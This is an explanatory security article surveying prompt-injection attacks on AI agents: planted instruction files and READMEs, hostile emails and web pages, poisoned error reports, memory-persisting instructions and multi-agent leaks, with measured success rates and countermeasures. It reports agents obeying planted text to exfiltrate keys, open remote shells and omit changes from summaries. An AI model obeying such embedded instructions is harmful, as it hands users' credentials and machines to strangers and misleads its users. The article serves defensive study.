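Isbarov and colleagues call the weakness structural, and the difference between the two channels supports this. The model also matters, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused the instructions even when they were in a file. Newer models may not all refuse, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, obeyed both kinds of attack. The researchers consider two such attacks per model too few to establish a trend. A model could avoid the problem by ignoring all instruction files, but the files would then be useless to honest maintainers.

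The danger also depends on the workflow's trigger. To steal the Gemini API key, the team replaced the trigger in Google's example with one that can give secrets to pull requests from forks, an option Google documents with a security warning. Isbarov and colleagues note that stealing the job's GitHub token does not require this change. However, GitHub's default of withholding secrets from pull requests from forks may also prevent an agent from running on them, because the agent cannot start without its model key, which may be a repository secret. The repositories most at risk are therefore those that deliberately give such pull requests access to secrets.

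Both kinds of instruction-file attack also worked outside GitHub, on GitLab and Hugging Face, in workflows that the team wrote itself using Claude Code.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest fix is a one-line setting in the step that downloads the repository. By default, this step leaves the job's GitHub token on the runner's disk, where the agent may be able to read it. The setting prevents this without affecting the review. It would have stopped the theft through a pull request description in OpenAI's workflow, and Google's workflow already used it. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model.

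Taking shell commands away from the agent protects against more attacks. In the tested instruction-file attacks, the agent still loaded the hostile file but could not run the commands the attacks used to reach credentials. The restriction is a serious drawback for workflows whose agents need to run tests or other programs. Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining it with the token setting as a minimum for any reviewer that accepts outside contributions, but caution that blocking the commands they tested does not rule out every way to reach a key.

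Neither measure protects the reviewer's judgement. In one scenario, a pull request contained a deliberately weak security check and a file instructing Claude to ignore that kind of problem. Claude found the weakness only when the file was absent. The attack could help an attacker get harmful code into a project, though it needed no shell command and stole no credential.

A workflow could instead delete instruction files from outside pull requests before the agent starts, but this would also interfere with legitimate changes to those files. The workflow would also need regular updates, because harnesses load other kinds of configuration from a repository and vendors keep adding more.

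Maintainers can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent run only on contributions from project members. They can also require a person to approve each run on an outsider's contribution, but once someone approves a run, the agent is as vulnerable as before. Both options remove much of the benefit of automatic review, since busy projects often want help with outsiders' contributions in particular.

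### What simulators miss

Researchers usually test prompt injection in simulators, where software imitates the agent's tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with results from AgentDojo (the suite of simulated emails and bank accounts mentioned earlier), InjecAgent, and ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. They adapted ten attack tasks and combined each with five models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. Of the 100 combinations, which they call channels, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching live result.

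On GitHub, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo detected four of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu detected none. Yet InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often overall than AgentDojo did.

This is possible because most of the attacks failed. A program that predicted failure every time would agree with GitHub in

55 / 69 ≈ 80%

of cases without detecting a single working attack. InjecAgent and ToolEmu earned all their agreement from attacks that failed live. AgentDojo's four detections improved its score, but it must have raised at least five more false alarms than either of the others to end up with a lower one. For a maintainer, the more useful measure is the share of working attacks that a simulator detects. That was 4/14, or 29%, for AgentDojo and zero for the other two.

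The simulators missed attacks mainly because they imitated a runner incompletely. Six of the ten tasks depended on something only a real runner has, such as the token left on its disk or an instruction file loaded with the operator's authority. In those tasks, a simulated shell returned nothing or an error, so the attack failed whatever the model did. Two other tasks could succeed in a simulator but not on GitHub, where a sandbox or network restriction blocked them. The last two were controls that a simulator could imitate properly.

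These simulators weren't designed to test repository workflows, and the team chose most of the tasks because they depended on a real runner. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the simulators handle email or banking. The sample is also small. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of working attacks detected is about 12% to 55% for AgentDojo and zero to 22% for the other two, so AgentDojo's advantage is uncertain.

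Live tests can also rule out attacks that look convincing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used for ideas, proposed planting an instruction in the output of a failed test, where an agent that repairs builds would read it. When the team tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent attached a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. GitHub's rules prevented the workflow from starting when the attempt came from an outsider's fork, so a simulator without those rules would have wrongly reported a serious vulnerability.

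## Instruction files and documents in a project folder

An agent on a developer's computer can often reach more credentials than a repository workflow holds. The attacker's text may already be in the folder where the agent starts, in an instruction file or in a document the agent reads while working, such as a README. A README introduces a project and usually explains how to install it.

### Files an agent obeys and files it reads

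At first, each coding tool had its own instruction file format. Gooding (2025), in *AGENTS.md gains traction as an open format for AI coding agents*, lists CLAUDE.md for Claude, GEMINI.md for Gemini and a separate file for GitHub Copilot. AGENTS.md was meant to replace these with a common format. According to Google Cloud, instruction files can influence which tools an agent uses, which other files it trusts and which actions it takes automatically.

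Instruction files influence agents because the harness presents them as the project's own instructions. Most models in the GitInject tests obeyed these instructions even when they were hostile. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* points out that a developer sees the same file as documentation. The AGENTS.md specification does not distinguish documentation from privileged instructions, and it gives no guidance for tools that load a file from an untrusted source.

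Some attackers use instruction files to manipulate their own agents. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* summarises a Check Point report on an attacker who broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies with Claude Code's help. Claude refused at first. The attacker then put penetration-testing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and Claude adopted them in every later session. Over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 executed commands. This was a jailbreak because the user wrote the file, but instructions that a stranger plants in someone else's project can persist across sessions in the same way.

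A README has no special status and normally enters the context as a tool result, where a model may have learned to be wary of orders. But a user who asks an agent to get a project running is in effect asking it to follow the README. An attacker can then add a step to the user's task instead of overriding it, much as in He and colleagues' to-do list example. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which such hidden instructions made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. These tests show that an attack can succeed often without an instruction file.

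### Why trusting a folder settles little

Coding tools commonly ask the user to trust a project folder before they load its settings and instructions. A developer who declines is better protected, so Weizman of Forever Security overstated the problem in telling Help Net Security that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". But a user who accepts is trusting the folder, and the files in it can change afterward.

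Codex, for example, follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Codex will then follow an AGENTS.md file that arrives there months later. Software can also create the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a simulated project in which a malicious code library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and created an AGENTS.md file. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. That answer is reasonable for credential theft, because a library that can write files can probably read keys without the agent's help.

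Some attacks run code before the user sees a trust prompt, or without one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, that let a project's configuration file run code before the prompt appeared. Check Point found that a project could make Codex load settings from the project folder and run the commands in them at startup without any prompt, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*. Codex did not check whether the settings had changed, so an attacker could first submit harmless ones and replace them after approval. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0, thirteen days after Check Point reported it on 7 August 2025.

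These were ordinary bugs that a new version could fix without removing anything developers wanted, whereas loading an instruction file is an intended feature. Waizman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* that Codex, when running without a person present, carried out an attacker's instructions from the project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request, and that the attack could expose credentials. He compares the file to a build script, which developers also run without reading every line.

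### The planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, whose software monitors coding agents, found an AGENTS.md instruction file used in a real attack. The file was in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. A coding agent working in that folder tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package, but Forever's software blocked the installation. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates Forever's report to 22 October 2026. The npm registry has since removed the package.

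Nobody knows how the file got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a compromised website. Browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click, and operating systems require approval before running a downloaded program, but not for a text file. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site Bleeping Computer checked a demonstration page and received a harmless file this way, which shows that the method works but not that the attacker used it here.

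Forever then tested the customer's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. To see whether Claude Code had a similar weakness, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file of their own. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* gives the results:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
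|---|---|---|
| Author of the file | The attacker | Forever's researchers |
| Goal | Install and run a malicious package | Redirect the agent's connection to its model through another server |
| Success rate | Over 90% | About 50% |
| Effect | Later sessions in any project also ran the attacker's command | The user's login token reached the researchers' server |

In the Claude test, the agent saved a change to its settings, and its requests then went to the researchers' server with the login token attached. Anthropic's service accepted the captured token as proof that the researchers were the user, and they took over the account without running any code on the computer. The server could also pose as the model and return commands for the harness to run. This normally required Claude Code to restart in the same folder, but in about a fifth of tests it worked within the same session.

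The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the attacks had different goals and used different files. Forever found Claude much harder to fool, but measuring the difference would require giving both agents the same task. Press accounts also disagree on what the 50% measures. Clubic applies it to the whole attack and Mynavi News to running remote code, while Help Net Security applies it to the settings change and gives the lower figure for code execution in the same session. Help Net Security's account is the most plausible because it separates the stages.

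The Claude test meets all three conditions for credential theft through a manipulated model. The attack on the customer did not meet them all, because the agent never installed the package and no credential is known to have left the computer. If the installation had succeeded, the package could have read anything the user could read. The researchers advise treating any computer that installed it as compromised.

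Forever's usage data suggests that running a coding agent in Downloads, which this attack requires, is common. About half of its customers do so at least sometimes, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that saves the hostile file. However, Forever's customers may not be typical, and one planted file is little evidence of how often attackers try this.

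### Whether there is anything to patch

Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. An agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working correctly, they say, just as a browser is when it displays a phishing page. On this view, users have to protect themselves by keeping agents out of the Downloads folder, reading any instruction file they did not write, and checking the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token.

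They are right that no single programming error explains the attack, and a harness cannot easily tell from a file's wording whether an attacker wrote it. But the comparison with browsers supports their conclusion less than it first appears to, because browser makers added warnings about known phishing pages even though they could not stop criminals from building them.

Vendors of coding agents could similarly have the harness ask for trust again when an instruction file is new or has changed since the user trusted the folder, or refuse to load such files from Downloads. Both of Forever's attacks depended on the agent changing its own settings without a person's approval, which the harness could also prevent. Claude Code normally asks for approval of such changes, and OpenClaw now limits which settings its agent can change. These measures would make it harder for a deceived agent to redirect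 its own connection or carry the attack into other projects, though planted text could still deceive the model.

The advice to users is sensible but hard to follow consistently. A developer can remember not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, but reading every instruction file in every downloaded project takes much longer, and a hostile instruction may look like an ordinary coding rule.

### Setup steps that lead to an attacker

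0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty programme for AI systems and sells a scanner for them, published two demonstrations that used no instruction file. *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes the first, an attack on the coding tool Cursor. The victim gave Cursor a link to a public repository whose README presented the attacker's steps as the solution to an error. The agent read the computer's environment variables, picked out an API key and opened a web page with the key in its address. The attacker's server recorded the address, including the key.

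The data left through the developer's own browser, so limiting the network requests of the agent's shell might not catch this. Odson and Morris report that an attacker can refine the text until it works, but they give no success rate. They consider the weakness impossible to patch as a single bug, because many different texts can lead a model to the same harmful action. They also blame Cursor's permissions, which a new version could change.

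The second demonstration, in June 2026, targeted Claude Code. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository in which no file contained the harmful command. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, Claude Code hit an error and ran the setup step that the error message recommended. That step started a script that fetched a command from the attacker's domain and ran it. This gave the attacker a remote shell on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions and access to keys for Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and GitHub.

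As in Khan's route into Cline, the model only started the program. It did not read any keys or the command that opened the shell. A person who followed the same setup notes would also have opened the shell, and developers run unfamiliar setup scripts every day. Using an agent mainly made the mistake faster and removed a chance for someone to check the script first.

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything the scripts download. This would help with mistakes and careless attacks. An attacker who controls the download could still change it between the check and the run, so the harness would have to run the exact content it displayed.

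Asking an agent to check a project's safety can lead to the same outcome. For the 2026 *Exploit Brief* from the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, researchers altered a copy of an open-source library and asked Claude Code and Codex to test its security. The documentation recommended a checking tool that was really the attacker's program, and both agents ran it. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5. The researchers stopped once they could run code on the machine, which an attacker could use to start a theft.

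### Tests on rule files in 2025

Pillar Security demonstrated the danger of instruction files in March 2025, well before these cases, with an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. Hidden text in a shared rule file, an instruction file that sets coding conventions, led Cursor and GitHub Copilot to put malicious code into the programs they wrote. Developers often copy rule files from public collections. The attack would leak a key only if the malicious code was designed to steal one and somebody later ran the program.

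In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured direct attacks on the developer's computer. Their test system, AIShellJack, has 314 attack instructions based on 70 methods from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They put the instructions into rule files for five real projects, asked Cursor or Copilot to reorganise the code, and recorded the commands the assistant ran. Both assistants ran commands without asking for approval. The researchers ran each test once.

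When Cursor chose the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues also compared Cursor and Copilot on one project, using the same models in both. Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 69.1% of the attacks in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 76.8% or 73.9% in Cursor (the paper gives both figures) and 41.1% in Copilot. The software around the model therefore made a large difference, although the study does not isolate which part of the software was responsible.

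The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command did not fully achieve it. They checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. With Cursor's automatic choice of model, attempts to obtain credentials succeeded in 68.2% of runs, and attempts to send data out succeeded in 55.6%. These were separate tests, so neither figure is a rate for complete thefts. Multiplying them gives about 38%, which would be the right estimate only if success at one step did not affect the chance of success at the next.

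Rewording the developer's request had little effect. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded whatever the wording, because Cursor found the rule file even when the request didn't mention it. When the researchers changed how the rule file presented the attack, the number that succeeded ranged from 0 to 19. So even in 2025, placing an attack in an instruction file was not enough, and the text also had to give the model a convincing reason to act.

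The percentages are out of date because they come from tests of mid-2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot. Liu and colleagues repeat them in their 2026 article without testing newer versions. Since the original tests, vendors have fixed several flaws in how their tools load project files, and some newer models resisted instruction-file attacks in GitInject.

More carefully prepared attacks still work, as Forever's results with Codex and AI Now's with newer models show. AI Now Institute also mentions a much cruder attack, in which the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik planted an instruction for agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code noticed and stopped, but other agents did not. The contrast between careful and crude attacks resembles the gap Ye and colleagues measured between tailored and ordinary injections, so testing a new model only on a fixed set of older attacks may make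 it look safer than it is.

### What an approval prompt shows

If the tests had kept approval prompts on, a developer could have stopped many of the attacks by reading the commands. That protection depends on what the prompt shows. Cursor displays the agent's proposed command and lets the developer run it once or also add it to a list of permitted commands. The prompt may not show that the agent is following a stranger's README, or what a script will do after it starts. In 0DIN's attack on Claude Code, the developer's terminal showed only two routine messages about setting up the project.

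Approval prompts also interrupt people constantly, and nearly all of them concern harmless commands. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 20,000 results from an attack, they will see a harmful one about once every 200 working days. Long before then, they will probably have stopped reading each command. This approval fatigue leads people to choose whichever answer will end the questions. Cybernews also says Claude Code users may stop checking carefully after too many interruptions.

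In Cursor, permanently approving a command could permit much more than the user intended. Odson and Morris found that Cursor recognised some approved commands by their opening words alone. On Windows, one common opening starts another shell, which runs whatever follows, so permanently approving it allows almost any command. They think a large share of users have done this, but they give no count. Claude Code instead stores the exact command, so it prompts the user again if a command differs slightly. Storing exact commands also led to the leaks that Apiiro found.

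A list of permitted commands can also fail for technical reasons. Liu and colleagues report that in versions of Cursor before 2.3, certain commands built into the shell ran without approval even when the list was empty. They also describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-62222, that could allow text hidden in a project's source code to make the assistant turn on automatic approval in its own settings. Copilot would then run terminal commands without asking the developer.

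An attentive user who reviews an agent's commands before approving them can still miss the attack. Liu and colleagues tested planted instructions that told Cursor to put harmful commands into the program it was writing, and the resulting file contained them in 277 of 314 runs. The commands would take effect when the developer next ran the program, a normal step that doesn't look like a request from the agent.

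Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review now use a second model, a classifier, to judge some actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. A classifier doesn't get tired, and people who see fewer requests may read them more carefully. But the classifier can make the same mistake as the agent if the attacker's program looks like a normal part of the task. In AI Now's tests, which used these modes, the agents ran the hostile program without asking the user.

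## Web pages, emails and service data

Developers choose which projects to download, but anyone can send them email. An agent that reads email, browses the web or queries an online service regularly takes in text from strangers. It has to read that text to do its job, so keeping the agent out of risky folders does not help.

### How a stranger's text enters an ordinary task

If a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, the harness fetches the messages and adds them to the context, along with any instructions planted in them. Web pages enter the context the same way, sometimes with text hidden from human readers. Business services also return text written by outsiders, which can include customers' complaints in a database or a visitor's form input in an error log. Developers can easily mistake this text for the company's own data.

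Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user. One method is to send a calendar invitation. *Notes from Underground*, a report on criminal forums by the email-security company Proofpoint, shows that an invitation can appear in a calendar before the recipient accepts it. An agent that summarises the week's meetings will then read the attacker's text as if it were a meeting agenda.

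### Signed-in sessions as credentials

A browser sends its session cookie with every request to a site where the user has logged in, so an agent working in the same browser can open the user's email or private code without a password. The cookie doesn't have to enter the agent's context. Until the session ends, an attacker who controls the agent can do much of what they could do with a stolen cookie.

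Browsers stop a script on one site from reading pages on another, so a malicious page in one tab normally can't read the email open in another tab. This rule doesn't stop an agent, which reads both pages as the user would and can carry text from one to the other.

If such an agent can also send data out, it has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that many browsers with built-in agents are weeks or months behind on security patches, so an attacker could combine an injection with an ordinary browser flaw.

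Misuse of a session becomes credential theft when the agent uses the session to reach a secret that works elsewhere, such as a key in a private repository, and sends that secret to the attacker. The misuse alone is not credential theft, because the session cookie stays with its owner.

An attacker may also be able to use the session without planting any text. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), Claude for Chrome did not check that a person had started the task. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, it read the data silently. The flaw is in the software around the model, since the attacker gives the model no text.

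### BioShocking

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published tests in which browser agents gave away login details as part of a game. LayerX called the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into obeying commands. The tests covered five AI browsers and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

The user opens the attacker's page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle on it. The puzzle's fictional rules lead the agent to accept actions it should recognise as wrong. The last step sends the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user is already signed in. The agent copies an SSH username and password from a file there and submits them to the attacker as part of the game. All six products did this, and none identified it as a violation of its safety rules. The researchers had prepared the file for a controlled test, so nobody lost a real credential.

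BioShocking combines prompt injection with a jailbreak, because the page contains the instructions and the fictional framing weakens the model's refusals. It also resembles He and colleagues' to-do list, since the user asked the agent to follow the puzzle's rules.

LayerX attributes the result to the game's fiction, but it reports no comparison in which a page just asked for the file. It also doesn't say how many attempts it made with each product. The game may have mattered less than LayerX thinks. More importantly, all six products took a password from a private repository and brought it back to a stranger's page.

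LayerX gives these responses from the vendors:

| Product | Date of report | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting on it |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude extension for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed |

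These are LayerX's descriptions. Mascellino (2026) repeats them in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and says his magazine had asked each vendor for comment.

LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads data from a signed-in account. This would probably have stopped the attack, because a user who had asked for help with a puzzle would not expect a request to read their employer's code. Asking would help less if the user's task also involved GitHub.

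### An email that led to stolen key files

If an agent can both read email and run commands, a stranger can use an email to reach files on the user's computer. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes a test of this by the AI-security company Straiker. The user had connected an inbox to Google's coding tool Antigravity and asked the agent to check recent emails and deal with them. One of these emails, sent by the tester, looked like a routine request for a company backup.

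The agent searched the computer for private keys, including SSH keys, packed them into an archive and uploaded it to the tester's server. Padilla Soqui shows the server receiving and unpacking the files. This happened during a security assessment, and he reports no real victim. He doesn't name the model or say how often the attack worked.

The user had to approve one request, which showed a script's name and location but not its contents, the files it would collect or the server it would contact.

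Padilla Soqui concludes that the agent became the attacker's "social engineer" and persuaded its own user that nothing was wrong, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. The script's harmless-looking name came from the attacker's email, and Antigravity's interface did not show the script's contents. After the upload, the agent disclosed the script and the destination in its summary, which one would not expect if it were trying to deceive its user. His recommendation that the harness, not the model, supply the command description shown to the user is still sound, and it goes further than Hall and Engelbrecht's.

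The breadth of the user's request also mattered. An agent asked to deal with the emails could treat a backup request as part of its task, whereas one asked only to summarise them would have no reason to look for key files.

Straiker reported the problem to Google on 13 July 2026. Google classed the report as a duplicate on 31 July, which suggests that it already had a similar one. It acknowledged Straiker's report on 7 August. The timeline Straiker published a week later does not list a fix.

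### Agentjacking

Tenet Security found a comparable weakness in data that developers have more reason to trust. Sentry is a widely used service that collects error reports from websites and apps. To submit a report, an app needs an identifier, which Sentry considers safe to publish because it lets people send reports but not read them. An outsider who finds the identifier can therefore submit a fake error.

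*New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors in Sentry. The agent retrieves the attacker's error report, which appears to contain Sentry's own repair advice, and follows it. This runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Making write-only access public was reasonable when people read the reports, but when an agent acts on them, an attacker can use the same access to take control of a computer.

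Tenet says it confirmed more than 100 real exploitable targets and had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with valid identifiers that would accept an outsider's report. An attacker could plant text at any of these organisations, but the count does not show how many let a coding agent read their error reports.

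According to Tenet, an attacker could use this access to steal credentials for build systems and to reach private code and cloud services. Muncaster reports no credentials stolen through agentjacking and no fix for it.

### Instructions that wait in memory

In all these cases, the agent acts soon after reading the planted text. An agent with long-term memory can also save the text and act on it weeks later. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of attack on a simulated email assistant.

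The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker sends an email containing a planted instruction. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the instruction enters its long-term memory.
2. In a later session, the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as their tax return. The assistant retrieves the saved instruction and emails the user's message to the attacker.

An attacker's text also gains authority when it is saved to memory, much as it does in an instruction file. The harness normally presents an email as a tool result, but it adds saved memories to the operator's standing instructions when a new session starts.

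Das and colleagues used an automated search to write the emails. In each round, a model proposed eight variants, the software ran them against the assistant, and a second model scored the results. The search stopped when an email got a perfect score or after 40 rounds. They then tested the best email on conversations not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

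The assistant used one of four kinds of memory. These were the attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, attacked with emails written for GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much recent conversation as fits in the context | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Passages from past conversations, found by search | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| A list of facts that the agent saves with a tool | 85% | 15% | 5% |
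| Facts that a separate model extracts from conversations | 80% | 85% | 0% |

Without long-term memory, the rate was 5% for Gemini and zero for the other two. The paper's headline range of 85–100% is for the most vulnerable memory type for each of the first two models. The result for GPT-5 mini with a saved list was much lower. The figures for GPT-5 probably understate the danger because the researchers did not adapt the emails to that model.

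Waiting did not consistently weaken the attack, but the order of the harmless sessions had a large effect. When the researchers shuffled the sessions and repeated the test 20 times, the attack on the assistant that kept recent conversations succeeded every time in 14 of the runs and much less often in the other six. A user's risk may therefore depend on chance features of their history.

The stolen data were financial, medical and other personal details, not credentials. A password the user typed into the chat could leak the same way, since the assistant forwards the user's message. A key in a file would be harder to steal, because the saved instruction would also have to make the agent open the file. The attacker in this test knew the assistant's standing instructions, memory system and tools, which is more realistic for a public product than for a company's private assistant.

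#### What protecting the memory costs

Das and colleagues tested four defences and measured how well the assistant still did seven types of ordinary task. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable memory:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Average success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% |
| Save nothing from a session that has read email | 5% | 71% |
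| Cut each saved passage to 80 characters | 30% | 89% |
| Block sending after any contact with outside text | 0% | 71% |

The last defence comes with a proof. Each session starts with the label U, for untainted. It changes permanently to T, for tainted, when the agent reads outside content or retrieves a memory labelled T. Every new memory takes the label of the session in which the agent saves it, and the harness blocks all sending tools in a T session. If the agent reads the attacker's email in session τ₁, saves the instruction as memory *m* and retrieves it in session τ₂, then

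label(τ₁) = T ⟹ label(*m*) = T ⟹ label(τ₂) = T,

so the agent cannot send anything in τ₂. This holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the model's judgement plays no part. It does depend on the labels following the text everywhere. If the agent manages to copy tainted text into a memory labelled U, the protection fails.

The restriction severely limits an email assistant, which can no longer read a message and then reply without the user stepping in. It failed completely at two of the seven types of task, both involving replies. Saving only the user's messages is less disruptive on average, but the assistant's success at recalling its own suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

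### Leaks across cooperating agents

Companies sometimes divide a job among several agents, so that the agent that reads a stranger's text isn't the one that can send email. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this separation protects private data. In its main set-up, a central agent, the orchestrator, passes a user's requests to one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends email.

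The database has a public table and a private one that holds social security numbers. Only privileged users can reach the private table, even through the agent, so an attacker without those privileges plants an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user asks an innocent question that brings up the planted text, the database agent reads the private numbers with that user's rights, which the access control allows. It then passes them to the orchestrator with a request to email them, and the email agent sends them to the attacker.

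Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knew the structure of the database and another for one who did not. They combined these with five innocent questions and three sizes of database, and repeated each combination ten times. That gives

10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000

runs for each of five models. The table shows the average number of user queries needed for one successful theft. Each range covers the three database sizes.

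| Model | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

These averages include attacks that rarely worked, so an attacker who knew which ones to use would do better. Against GPT-4.1, for instance, the attack that combined several forms of persuasion needed 10 to 17 queries when the attacker did not know the structure.

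Even a low rate can matter in a large organisation. Naik and colleagues point out that at one success in 500 queries, a company of 100 people could leak the data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query a day that brings up the planted text. There would then be one leak on average in that time, and if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

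Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record depended on the attacker's goal. In a set-up without an email agent, the attacks tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table, where the attacker could read them. These attacks succeeded against Claude once in 78 queries on average with the smallest database and much less often with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude's training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular, though they did not test this.

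A strong model in the central role also gave little protection if the agent below it was weak. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, a theft took only 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the planted instruction so that it reached Claude as an ordinary-looking request from another agent. With the roles reversed, the attacks needed at least 84 queries or failed. This suggests that the most resistant model should go where outside text enters the system, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

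The same route would work for a private table of API keys, which, unlike social security numbers, are credentials. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The role of rephrasing is more likely to remain relevant, because agents that work together routinely summarise text for one another.

### Evidence of real use

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. To judge what criminals are doing, it helps to distinguish between planted text found on a website, attempts in which an agent read and acted on such text, and confirmed credential thefts.

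Most of the public evidence concerns text that researchers found. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten planted instructions on live websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was a request for an API key. Others were meant to delete an agent's files or make it send $5,000 through PayPal. Some were only meant to make agents credit a particular person with the page's content or refuse to answer questions about it.

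Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani considers the PayPal text ready for use rather than a test, because it gives the exact amount and steps. These details are good evidence of what whoever wrote it wanted, but they don't show that any agent paid. The request for an API key may have come from an exercise, because the text around it mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in hacking competitions. The article reports no stolen key.

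Google searched far more pages and found a similar mixture. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), its researchers scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known patterns of planted instructions. The scan produced many false alarms because articles about prompt injection often quote examples. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used Gemini and human reviewers to remove them. The remaining texts included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine tricks and some malicious instructions.

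The number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The percentage doesn't show how many texts there were. Google thought most came from individual website owners who were running experiments or pranks and didn't use the more advanced methods that researchers had published. The search left out social media and could find only known patterns, so it might have missed a carefully written attack.

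Criminals are preparing more serious attempts. Proofpoint found tools for sale on closed forums to generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. One sample, a web advertisement, was meant to make an agent search local files for passwords. Most of the others targeted financial data or spreadsheets.

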